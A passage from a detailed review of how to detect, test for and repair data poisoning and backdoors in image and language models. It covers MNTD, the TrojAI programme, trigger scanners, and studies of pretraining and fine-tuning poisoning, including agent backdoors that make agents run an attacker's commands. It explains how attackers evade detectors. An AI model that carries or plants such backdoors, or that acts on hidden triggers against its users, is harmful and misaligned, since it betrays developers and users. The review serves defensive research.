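| None | 100% (93.5%) | 65% (92.3%) | 35% (92.4%) |
| 0.1 | 0% (93.3%) | 9% (86.5%) | 17% (86.1%) |
| 0.25 | 0% (92.7%) | 3% (71.9%) | 8% (73.0%) |
| 0.5 | 1% (90.8%) | 9% (46.0%) | 9.5% (47.0%) |

In transfer learning, denoising stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy. In training from scratch, even the weakest noise lowered accuracy by about six points, so the abstract's claim of a "negligible drop" does not hold there. In the same tests, friendly noise did slightly better than denoising against gradient matching, with 8% attack success and 87.6% accuracy.

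Some of that six-point loss may have occurred because the defended and undefended networks trained differently. The same explanation could apply to Hong, Carlini and Kurakin's test of Deep k-NN. The defence removed only 31 of the 500 poisons, along with 464 clean images, yet the attack's success rate fell to 3% and accuracy fell to 86.3%. It may also explain the same pattern in Han and colleagues' results.

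Starting from a network pretrained on a large public image collection also helped. Gradient matching then succeeded only 14% of the time without denoising, and never with σ = 0.25, where accuracy was 79.0% instead of 71.9%. On Tiny ImageNet, bullseye polytope still succeeded every time at σ = 0.1, and its success rate fell to 10–15% only at σ = 0.25.

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin point out that the attacks failed even at perturbation sizes for which they could certify nothing. Either the proof greatly understates the defence's robustness, or existing attacks are far weaker than they could be. An attack designed to survive denoising would help to show which, but they leave designing one to future work.

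## Can a trained model be tested for poisoning and repaired?

Many developers start from a model that someone else trained, and they often don't have access to the training data. Filters, robust training and purification can't help them because the training is over. They have only the finished model and perhaps a few clean examples of their own. A customer who rents access to a model may see its answers but not its parameters.

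Researchers who test finished models mostly look for backdoors, often called trojans. A test of the model itself could detect a backdoor whether the supplier poisoned the training data or altered the parameters directly.

### A detector trained on thousands of models

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, used whole models as training examples. Their detector, Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), needs only a model's answers. The defender prepares it in four steps:

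1. Collect a small clean dataset, which in most of the tests was 2% of the size of the full training set.
2. Train 2,048 clean "shadow" models on it, and another 2,048 with a different random backdoor in each.
3. Send the same ten inputs to every shadow model and join its answers into one vector. With ten classes, this gives 100 numbers per model.
4. Train a small network, the meta-classifier, to tell from this vector whether a model has a backdoor.

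Since the defender doesn't know the real trigger, the shadow models need a wide variety of triggers. Xu and colleagues generated them all with one formula:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − α)t + αx)

Here m is 1 for the pixels the trigger covers and 0 elsewhere, t is the trigger's pattern and α is its transparency. If α = 0.9, a trigger pixel of 200 over an image pixel of 100 gives 110. For each shadow model, the program picks m, t, α, the attacker's chosen label and the share of poisoned data at random.

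Random queries reveal little, because a backdoored model answers most inputs as a clean one would. The defender therefore starts from random noise and adjusts the queries and the meta-classifier together:

min over X, θ of Σ_i L(META(f_i(x_1), …, f_i(x_10); θ), b_i)

X denotes the set of ten queries, θ the meta-classifier's parameters, and f_i the i-th shadow model. The label b_i is 1 if that model has a backdoor and 0 if not. This requires the shadow models' parameters, which the defender has. Testing the suspect model requires only its answers to the ten finished queries.

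The results are given as AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Across nine tests on images, speech, electricity records and film reviews, MNTD averaged 0.97. On CIFAR-10 it scored 0.92 for backdoors triggered by small patches and 0.95 for those triggered by faint patterns spread over the whole image. Preparing MNTD for handwritten digits took about 14 hours, after which it could check a model in three milliseconds.

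The meta-classifier needed backdoored shadow models in its training set. When it was trained on clean models alone, its CIFAR-10 scores fell to 0.64 and 0.74, and on some other tasks it did no better than guessing.

### Backdoors that MNTD had not seen

Xu and colleagues then tested the detector on backdoors unlike those in its training set:

| What was new | AUC on handwritten digits | AUC on CIFAR-10 |
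|---|---|---|
| Trigger shape, such as a heart or a diagonal line | 0.97–1.00 | 0.89–0.98 |
| Trigger moves every class to the next one, instead of all to one class | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Attacker inserts the backdoor into a finished model | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Backdoor stays inactive until the user fine-tunes the model | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Defender's shadow models use a different, similar dataset | 0.99–1.00 | 0.83–0.94 |

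The detector also scored 0.81 to 0.90 on architectures that were not in its training set, in a test with photographs of cats and dogs. This is better evidence of generalisation than SAGE's results, since SAGE always had two samples of the attack it was looking for.

But the new backdoors had a lot in common with the old ones. A heart-shaped trigger fits the same formula as a square one, with a different m. In the main tests, the attacker poisoned 5 to 50% of the training data and gave the poisons wrong labels, and the triggers worked at least about 90% of the time. Narcissus, the clean-label backdoor, needed only 0.05% of the data. The CIFAR-10 networks were also small, with an accuracy of about 61%, so the results may not carry over to the larger networks used today.

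MNTD also needs the defender's data to be clean. It was one of the five defences that Zeng and colleagues weakened with a few bad examples.

An attacker who had the meta-classifier and its queries could also train a model to pass the test, by minimising

L_train + λ · L_mal

where L_train is the usual loss, including the backdoor, and L_mal is the detector's suspicion score. This always fooled the standard detector and hardly weakened the backdoor. Xu and colleagues responded by giving the meta-classifier random parameters, drawn afresh for each inspection, and adjusting only the queries. The attacker could then practise only against other random versions. Under this attack the AUC averaged 0.89, and the lowest score was 0.76.

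This attacker controls the whole training process. An attacker who can only poison data would have to find examples that make the developer's own training produce a model that passes, which is much harder.

### The TrojAI programme

Xu and colleagues built both the detector and the models they tested it on. TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, had different groups build the detectors and the models. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), covers 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models range from tiny malware detectors to language models with nine billion parameters.

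The programme ran as a series of competitions. In each round, the organisers published some models for the teams to learn from and kept others hidden. For the image round of February 2021, they published 1,007 models and kept two hidden sets of 288. Each team submitted its detector as a self-contained program, and NIST ran it offline on the first hidden set. The best detectors also ran on the second set, which could show whether a team had learned about the first set by submitting repeatedly.

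The early triggers were coloured polygons on traffic signs. Others were colour filters over a whole photograph, or patches that worked only on one class or in one position. The organisers often added ineffective triggers to some of the training images, so that a model had to learn the exact rule instead of reacting to any patch.

### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

The teams settled on two main methods. One of them, weight analysis, examines the model's parameters without running it. The defender calculates statistics for the parameters, such as the eigenvalues of each layer, and compares them with those of models known to be clean or backdoored. Another version sorts the parameters and trains a simple classifier on them. Sorting helps because the neurons in a layer can swap places without changing what the network does, so two equivalent networks may store the same numbers in a different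 order.

Weight analysis is fast, and it worked best on small models when the defender had other models to compare them with. In large models, the traces of a backdoor were too faint to stand out statistically. Later rounds may have made the method look better than it is, because the organisers inserted backdoors into pretrained models, so the parameters had changed little from a common starting point. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that this made detection easier in some ways.

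The other method, trigger inversion, tries to reconstruct the trigger. An early version, Neural Cleanse, searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign pictures from every other class to class y:

min over m, t of Σ L(f((1 − m)·x + m·t), y) + λ‖m‖

The sum runs over clean pictures x, and the last term penalises large patches. The defender repeats the search for each class. If nine of the ten resulting patches cover 60 to 80 pixels but the patch for "bird" covers only 12, the model has a suspicious shortcut to "bird", and that patch probably resembles the trigger.

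Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being small and causing inputs from every class to be misclassified as the same one. In Xu and colleagues' tests, it scored 0.90 to 0.92 on handwritten digits but only 0.54 to 0.57 on CIFAR-10. It did little better than guessing when the trigger moved each class to the next. Triggers in text are harder still to find, because a search can't change a word slightly the way it can a pixel. PICCOLO, a TrojAI method, avoided this problem by representing words in a form that can change continuously.

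Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion with such improvements arguably the most successful approach in the competitions, especially once the models grew larger. It takes much more computation than weight analysis. It can also work on clean-label backdoors, where the poisoned examples are correctly labelled. *Pick your Poison* (2023) tested Neural Cleanse and an improved version of it on backdoors with correct and incorrect labels. When both kinds were equally effective, the clean-label backdoors were slightly easier to detect.

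A defender may also have just one suspect model and nothing to compare it with. One of the better TrojAI methods for this case trains several "student" models to imitate the suspect. If the suspect has a backdoor, its parameters tend to differ in size from the students'.

### Detectors that failed on new models

Many TrojAI detectors did better on the published models than on the hidden ones. In the February 2021 round, one team's second, third and fourth entries did very well on the published models but poorly on both hidden sets. Its fifth entry did worse on the published models but better on the hidden ones, and passed the programme's target. The entries that Reese and colleagues examined did not do much better on the first hidden set than on the second, so the teams had probably not learned to exploit the first set.

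Detectors could also fail on the next round of the same task. Reese and colleagues took detectors from three image rounds, held between August 2020 and February 2021, and tested each on the models from the other two rounds. One team's detectors for the second round did well on that round but poorly on the other two. Another team's detectors did well on the last round but not on the earlier ones. A third team's detectors generalised better over time, and its final entries did well on the first and last rounds and reasonably well on the middle one.

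These results are less encouraging than those for MNTD. Xu and colleagues mostly changed one thing at a time, while each TrojAI round changed several, such as the triggers, architectures and training recipe. The TrojAI rounds are closer to what a real defender faces.

Moving between kinds of data was harder still. A method that worked on images often failed on text, and the teams needed a lot of work to adapt it. Results also varied widely between rounds. Reese and colleagues set a minimum AUC of 0.85 for including a detector in their detailed analysis:

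- In a round on models that detect malicious PDF files, 120 detectors met the standard.
- In the object-detection round of February 2023, only one team met it.
- In a round on models that detect Windows malware, no detector did. Five got in after the analysts lowered the standard, with an average of 0.72.
- In the last language-model round, in October 2024, every score was below 0.6.

Size alone can't explain these failures, since the Windows models took up only about 3.4 megabytes each.

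Detectors with good average scores could still do poorly on some types of trigger. In a text round in January 2022, 25 of the better detectors correctly judged 86% of models that lacked one type of phrase trigger, but only 32% of those that had it. In another text round, in September 2021, the figures were 91% for models with single-word triggers and 77% for those with phrase triggers.

An attacker might also escape detection by settling for a less reliable backdoor. Reese and colleagues tested this with models that the organisers had left out because their triggers worked too rarely. Detection was only slightly worse for models that answer questions about a text, with the median AUC falling by less than 0.05. For language models, the four best detectors all scored a perfect 1.0 on the official test set, but their scores varied widely on 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the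 time, and the worst was close to guessing. The official set also had only 12 models, so even the perfect scores are weak evidence.

False alarms were a problem throughout. A model can learn a shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, without any attack, and a detector may mistake this for a backdoor. False alarms would matter more in practice than in the competitions, where about half the models had backdoors. If ten in every 1,000 downloadable models had one, a detector that correctly judged 90% of backdoored models and 90% of clean ones would flag nine backdoored models and 99 clean ones.

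### Probes that need the trigger

One TrojAI experiment had much better results on language models, but it answered a different question. As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a vector for the latest word. Reese and colleagues collected these vectors from 40 models with known backdoors. For each backdoor and each layer, they calculated the average vector μ_on for texts that set off the backdoor and the average μ_off for texts that did not. They then gave each new text the score

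s = (μ_on − μ_off) · z

where z is the new text's own vector. This simple detector is called a linear probe. A high score means that the text's vector lies in the direction of those that set off the backdoor.

The AUC of the best layer for each backdoor averaged 0.935, with a median of 0.993. The signal was usually clear by the fourth layer of 32. The probes did almost perfectly (0.998) when the attacker had trained the model to give the planted response straight after the trigger, and less well (0.865) when the response could come anywhere later in the text. All these figures are slightly too high because the best layer was chosen by its score on the test data.

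A defender can't use the probes to find out whether an unfamiliar model has a backdoor, because they classify texts rather than models, and calculating μ_on requires examples that contain the trigger. Reese and colleagues also tried a sparse autoencoder, which learns to break a model's internal vectors into thousands of simpler features without any information about the trigger. Some features matched recognisable ideas, such as quantity or the past, but the researchers could not link any feature to the backdoor in the one backdoored model they studied.

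### Attacks without a trigger

All these methods were built to find triggers, so trigger inversion has nothing to reconstruct in a triggerless attack. *MetaPoison* (2020) points out that the attack's only visible effect may be one extra mistake, which is very hard to notice.

Neither Xu and colleagues nor the TrojAI organisers tested their detectors on triggerless attacks. A defender could train MNTD on shadow models poisoned this way, but its ten queries would have to reveal a change around a single input, and that input could be almost anything. Weight analysis might have a better chance because it doesn't look for a trigger. But it already has trouble finding backdoors in large models, and a change to one prediction may be even harder to detect.

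A defender who knows which inputs matter, such as the owner of a door camera with a fixed list of staff, can test the model on those inputs and compare its answers with those of another supplier's model.

### Repairing a poisoned model

A defender who suspects a model can throw it away, but a large one may be too expensive to replace. TrojAI therefore added rounds on repair in 2024, and scored them with a measure called fidelity:

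fidelity = (ASR_before − ASR_after) / ASR_before × ACC_after / ACC_before

ASR is the attack success rate and ACC is the clean accuracy. If a repair cuts ASR from 95% to 19% and ACC from 90% to 85.5%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76.

Reese and colleagues single out two methods as promising. Selective amnesia (SEAM) trains the model on clean pictures with random labels until it forgets both its normal task and the backdoor. Training on a few correctly labelled pictures then restores the normal task but not the backdoor. ETF-FT replaces the last layer with a fixed, symmetrical arrangement of random weights and retrains the other layers on a little clean data. Neither method requires knowledge of the trigger.

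They nevertheless conclude that completely removing a backdoor is still an unsolved problem. Repairs can weaken a backdoor, but the defender can't be sure that it is gone. Fidelity depends on the attack success rate, which nobody can measure without the trigger. Repair also tends to reduce accuracy, with no benefit if the model was clean to begin with. Backdoors designed with cryptography to be undetectable are another open problem.

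If the training data is still available and someone has identified the poisons, the defender can retrain the model without them. This solves the problem but may take a lot of compute. Machine unlearning takes less, because it adjusts the finished model until it resembles one that never saw the chosen examples. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues trained models on a mixture of clean and poisoned data, including targeted and backdoor attacks, then tried to unlearn the poisoned part. According to the summary in *The Unseen Threat* (2026), effects of the attacks remained in the models' internal representations and decision boundaries, even though the poisons were known.

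In practice, the defender may find only some of the poisons. Retraining can then also fail, because the remaining poisons restore the backdoor, as Schoepf and Foster (2024) explain in *Potion*. Their method tries to unlearn the whole backdoor using only the poisons already found. It lowered accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the earlier method it builds on. *Delta-Influence* (2024) extends this kind of repair to gradient matching, a triggerless attack. To unlearn the poisons, it uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a prediction.

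## Do the defences work for language models?

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. In pre-training, it learns from a huge amount of text, much of it from the public web. Developers then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples, which teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Anyone who can publish a web page may be able to add poisoned text to the pre-training data. Poisoned fine-tuning examples would usually have to come from a dishonest contractor or a dataset that the developer downloads.

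Some targeted poisoning attacks plant a backdoor in a language model, so that a certain phrase triggers behaviour the attacker chose, such as writing nonsense or insecure code. Others need no trigger phrase and make the model express a false claim or an attitude about one subject, such as a drug or a politician, whenever that subject comes up.

Some of the image defences have no direct equivalent for text. The attacker writes whole documents instead of making faint changes to existing ones, so there is no perturbation budget and no noise to remove. The closest thing to purification is to have another model paraphrase every example.

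### Poisoning with 250 documents

Earlier work on pre-training attacks assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough to poison a model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. The standard training set had about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

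The poisons taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, a behaviour Souly and colleagues chose because they could measure it without fine-tuning. They measured perplexity, which is how hard a text is to predict. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, it rose by over 200 at every model size, but the attack did not work with 100.

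The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000. The table compares this with the older assumption of 0.1%. The bottom row is a hypothetical dataset far larger than any that Souly and colleagues tested.

| Training set | 250 documents as a share of the tokens | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model) | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
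| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-parameter model) | 0.00016% | 155,000 |
| 15 trillion tokens | 0.0000028% | 8.9 million |

An attacker could poison both the smallest and the largest model with 250 documents, so collecting more clean data is not a defence in itself. If the attack depended on the poisoned share of the training data, the largest model would have required about 5,400 documents. A larger collection also gives the attacker more places to plant them.

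Filtering is also harder because the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays constant as the dataset grows. A filter that removed 60% of 250 poisoned documents would leave 100, too few for the attack to work in these tests. But the attacker could publish 2,500, and the filter would have to remove 96% to leave the same 100. The number of false alarms also grows with the dataset. If ordinary documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model's training set contained about 155 million documents. A filter that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 would flag 155,000 clean documents. The developer could discard them all without much harm, but could hardly inspect them all to find 250 poisoned ones. Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data would be impractical too, because certifying against 250 inserted documents takes at least 500 models.

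The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained the openly available Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

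Later training on clean data did weaken a backdoor in a separate experiment. Souly and colleagues taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Once the trigger worked almost every time, they trained the model on only clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The success rate fell slowly, at a pace that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training. They tried only three mixtures, too few to establish a rule, and did not test whether backdoors survive the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a product.

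### Backdoors that survive clean fine-tuning

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this with agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They poisoned 0.1% of the tokens to plant a backdoor that would make the agent run a command of the attacker's choice. They then trained the models as agents on clean data, using example answers, human preferences and finally reinforcement learning, which rewards completed tasks.

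The attack survived all three stages. When the trigger was a kind of text that occurs in ordinary requests, the attack worked on 92.7% of test prompts for the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, it worked on only 10.5% of prompts, even for the largest model. These figures count a prompt as a success if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. Without the trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of attempts, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

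The attack was much weaker with fewer poisoned documents. With 2,500, a two-hundredth of the usual number, the rare trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% in the matching run with the usual number. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed to produce gibberish are therefore a poor guide to how many it takes to plant a harmful action that survives fine-tuning.

Hu and colleagues expect filtering to be difficult, because a filter would have to catch nearly every poison and the poisoned text can look ordinary. They consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run. A developer could limit the agent's permissions, isolate it from the rest of the computer, or ask a person to approve risky commands. These measures don't depend on the trigger, but Hu and colleagues did not test how well they stop this attack.

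### Eleven defences for fine-tuning data

In *Phantom Transfer* (February 2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues reported an attack on fine-tuning data that survived every data-level defence they tried. The poisoned datasets contained up to 52,000 ordinary-looking questions and answers. Models trained on them became favourable towards Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom.

Some of the defences had far more information about the attack than a real defender would. One used a language model as a judge and told it the attack's method and target. Another was a classifier trained on samples of the poison. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1 Mini, an OpenAI model. Each figure is the share of 50 questions, such as requests to name a favourite country, that the model answered with the attacker's subject. This share was close to zero after training on clean data.

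| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard a random 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Unusual word frequencies | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% |
| The same, compared with a clean version of the dataset | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Language-model judge | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| Judge that knows the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrase every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
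| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Isolation forest (finds examples that are easy to separate from the rest) | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% |
| SPECTRE | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

The top row is a control, which leaves ten defences. The judges and word-frequency filters never found more than 6% of the poisoned examples. Their basic versions flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of clean examples, so they did no better than chance. However, both kinds of filter found every poisoned example of a backdoor with a conspicuous trigger word. The classifier prevented the attitude towards Stalin but none of the others.

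Paraphrasing had the largest effect, but a developer could not rely on it. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which understates the fall from 78% to 24% for Reagan. The figure for the United Kingdom rose, though, and on the larger GPT-4.1 the figure for Reagan fell only from 80% to 60%.

A large limitation of these results is that every example in the main datasets was poisoned. Spectral signatures and activation clustering look for a minority that differs from the rest of the data, so they could be expected to fail without a clean majority. The attack also depended on the share of poisoned examples, unlike the backdoors of Souly and colleagues. A dataset with 2,000 poisons among 5,000 examples was as effective as one with 4,000 among 10,000, so mixing in clean data would weaken the attack. The danger is greatest when a whole dataset comes from a supplier the developer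 has no reason to trust. Still, a backdoor version with poison in half of its 50,000 examples survived both paraphrasing and the fully informed judge.

Draganov and colleagues advise developers to audit models after training and inspect their internals, as well as checking the data. In their tests, asking the model directly about its preferences raised suspicion every time for the ordinary attack, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. Direct questions worked much less well on backdoored models, which showed the attitude only after a trigger. Petri, an automated auditor in which one language model questions the model being tested and another judges the conversation, barely separated poisoned models from clean ones. They also suggest comparing the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, but did not test this.

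### Checking answers against known facts

A defender can also leave the training data alone and check what the model writes. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a public collection of training text, with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered data gave more harmful answers but did as well as clean models on standard medical tests. A review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, puts the increase at 4.8%. *Data poisoning*, a summary of the study by the software company Amplyfi, says that fine-tuning, careful prompting and letting the model look up documents were not enough to correct the damage.

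Alber and colleagues had more success with a knowledge graph, a database of relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. A program picks out the medical phrases in an answer and looks them up. If the answer recommends a drug for a disease and the graph contains no such relationship, the program flags it. This caught 91.9% of the harmful content. The reported F1 score of 85.7% implies that about one flag in five was a false alarm. That proportion would rise in ordinary use if harmful answers were rarer than in the test. NYU Langone, the hospital system where one of the researchers works, says the check is fast enough to run almost as the model answers.

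The screening needs no trigger and does not depend on how the attacker made the poisons. But it can check only the kinds of fact that somebody has catalogued. It would not detect a favourable attitude towards a politician, or an answer that leaves out an important warning. It might also flag correct advice about a new drug until someone updates the graph.

### Searching a model for its trigger

For backdoors, a defender with access to a model's parameters can try to recover the trigger. Searching every possible phrase would take too long, because language models choose among tens of thousands of tokens. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrowed the search by making the model reveal its own poison. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and those in their experiments reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. Their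 scanner, built at Microsoft, works as follows:

1. Give the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings.
2. Find strings of characters that recur in the output.
3. Cut these into short candidate triggers and score each one.
4. Put the ten best candidates in front of ordinary questions, and flag the model if any of them changes its answers enough.

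The score of a candidate x is an average over several ordinary prompts p:

score(x) = average of [γ·A(x, p) + δ·H(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p)]

Low scores are suspicious. A measures attention, the weight a model gives to earlier tokens when processing later ones. In backdoored models, the prompt's tokens gave little weight to the trigger, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. H measures the randomness of the output, which drops when a trigger forces a particular response. D measures how likely the model's usual answer remains when the candidate is present. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the balance between the three.

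Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models that repeated a fixed hostile sentence (87.8%) and five of the six that wrote insecure code. In the fixed-sentence test, it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a sample this small is compatible with a true rate of up to about 21%.

The scanner also did better than two other recent methods. On 12 backdoored copies of Llama-3.1-8B, it detected 83%, compared with 77% for BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the planted response, and 42% for ICLScan, which must be given the planted response beforehand. BAIT works only on fixed responses.

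These results are far better than those of the last TrojAI language-model round, where every score was below 0.6. But Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned 45 of the 47 models themselves, and their two tasks used only two trigger phrases. The final step relied on a separate test for each planted behaviour, one for fixed responses and one for insecure code, so a defender would need further tests to recognise other behaviours. All the backdoors came from fine-tuning, and extracting 250 poisoned documents from a pre-training set of hundreds of billions of tokens may be harder.

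Backdoors often respond to incomplete or altered versions of their trigger, so the scanner does not need to recover the exact phrase. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could set off a backdoor. But Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train the model further so that it reacts only to the exact phrase, and they did not test the scanner against such a model.

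### Triggers without a fixed phrase

A trigger may also be a topic or a situation. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. When the researchers let the model write freely 512 times, only one output related to the trigger. The first step of the Microsoft scanner depends on such leaks, though the researchers did not run the full scanner. Their own method, which compares the internal activity of models, ranked that output second among the 512. The outputs ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers, so an analyst would still have to recognise which result mattered. The second-ranked output pointed to the right subject but would not have set off the backdoor.

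Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers of this kind, such as the year being 2028, from a model's internals. They assumed that the defender already knows what the backdoor does. Their methods worked on simple artificial backdoors and failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger, which the defender can use to weaken the backdoor.

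It may be easier to notice a backdoor in action than to find its trigger in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes linear probes that detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Their AUC was above 0.99 even when they were built from general contrasting statements that did not contain the trigger, whereas the TrojAI probes needed examples of it. The 2026 experiments used a few specially made models, though, and an attacker who knew the probe might train a backdoor to avoid it.

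Detecting a trigger inside a model does not necessarily provide a way to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with one and eight billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but suppressing one of these features did not always stop the switch, while suppressing certain other features did.

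### What Microsoft does about poisoned models

In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft presents its scanner as one of several layers of protection. It also recommends securing the systems that build and release models, testing models before release, and monitoring them in use. The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer who only rents access can't use it. It works best on backdoors that produce fixed responses, and may miss triggers that a developer planted as a hidden mark of ownership. Microsoft also scans prominent models in its online catalogue for malware. That protects customers from malicious code hidden in a model's files, but would not detect a backdoor learned from poisoned data, because such a backdoor is not code.

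The company's researchers have since studied agents, where a backdoor can do more than produce bad text. In November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) described in *Trained to betray* how poisoned datasets and ready-trained models can make coding agents run an attacker's program. The same week, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reported that changing fewer than ten neurons, the small units of a network, can plant a backdoor in a capable agent, and that leading AI agents can find such changes by inspecting the model's parameters. The researchers made those backdoors by editing parameters directly. Poisoned training data usually changes parameters throughout a model, so the same inspections may not work against it.

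## Why do defences fail on attacks they were not built for?

When researchers write that a defence generalises, they may mean any of four things. It may work against a new algorithm of the same type, such as a different way of making triggers. It may work against another type of attack, as when a defence designed only for backdoors also stops triggerless poisoning. It may work on other data and larger models. Or it may withstand an adaptive attacker.

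A defence that works against one attack may not work against another. Suppose an attacker stamps the same small checkerboard on 500 pictures and labels them "bird". The defender responds with a filter that looks for any patterned block of 4 by 4 pixels that appears identically in more than 50 pictures, and discards those pictures.

- If the next attacker stamps a small heart instead, the filter still removes every poison.
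- If a triggerless attacker alters each picture differently, nothing recurs and the filter finds no poisons.
- If the data consists of hospital scans that all carry the manufacturer's logo, the filter discards the whole dataset.
- If an attacker who knows the rule varies the brightness of each stamp slightly, no block recurs exactly. The network still learns the checkerboard.

Published defences have similar weaknesses. SAGE stopped nearly all the triggerless attacks in its tests but did worse against backdoors. Many TrojAI detectors failed on the next round's models, and attackers got most of their altered images past De-Pois. Accuracy tests can also miss backdoors. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), flipped labels visibly lowered accuracy, but backdoors that worked at least 96.67% of the time lowered it by at most 3.3 percentage points.

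### Is there a signal that every attack must leave?

The best argument for a general defence is that every attack has to change what the model learns. Hammoudeh and Lowd reason that if an attacker controls only a few training examples, those examples must have an unusually strong influence on the model's prediction for the target. This reasoning applies to both triggerless attacks and backdoors, in text as well as images.

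A rough calculation shows how far an attacker could suppress this signal. Suppose that the clean data favours the correct label by a margin m, and that each of k poisons pulls the prediction the other way by an amount a. The attack succeeds only if

k · a > m, so a > m/k

If m = 1, five poisons must each pull by more than 0.2 on average, but 500 need only just over 0.002 each. The attacker can't reduce the total pull below m, but can spread it over more poisons until none stands out. A strong pull also doesn't prove that an example is poisoned. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that networks can learn rare cases from one or two examples, so a clean picture of an unusual dog may strongly influence the prediction for a similar dog. Influence is still the hardest of the proposed signals to remove, because the attack can't succeed without it, but to use it the defender has to know which predictions to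 examine.

Unusual gradients are easier to hide, because gradient matching constrains only the poisons' combined gradient. An attacker might therefore be able to bunch the individual gradients together, a weakness that EPIC's designers did not test. Some defences look instead for examples that the network learns unusually quickly. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) considers an attacker who deliberately slows this learning. The resulting backdoor worked 99.99% of the time, but the optimised triggers transferred poorly between separately trained models, which is a real obstacle for an attacker who controls only the data.

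Added noise and purification rely on poisons being fragile, since a small change to a poison may ruin its effect. But an attacker can prepare for such changes, as Geiping and colleagues did by simulating random crops and flips. Similarly, *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* (2023) optimises poisons against the model least favourable to the attack among those near the expected one, so that their effect is more likely to survive differences between training runs. Detectors that look for fragile predictions in a finished model have the same problem. TeCo, for example, corrupts an input more and more heavily and checks how consistently the model responds. According to *TED-LaST* (2025), attackers can evade it by making the model respond to triggered inputs as consistently as to clean ones.

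Poisoned and clean pictures often separate in feature space, but an attacker can avoid this. Qi and colleagues added the trigger to some pictures without changing their correct labels, which forces the network to consider the rest of the picture too. They kept the backdoor effective by using a weak trigger in training and a stronger one afterwards.

### When the trigger is an ordinary feature

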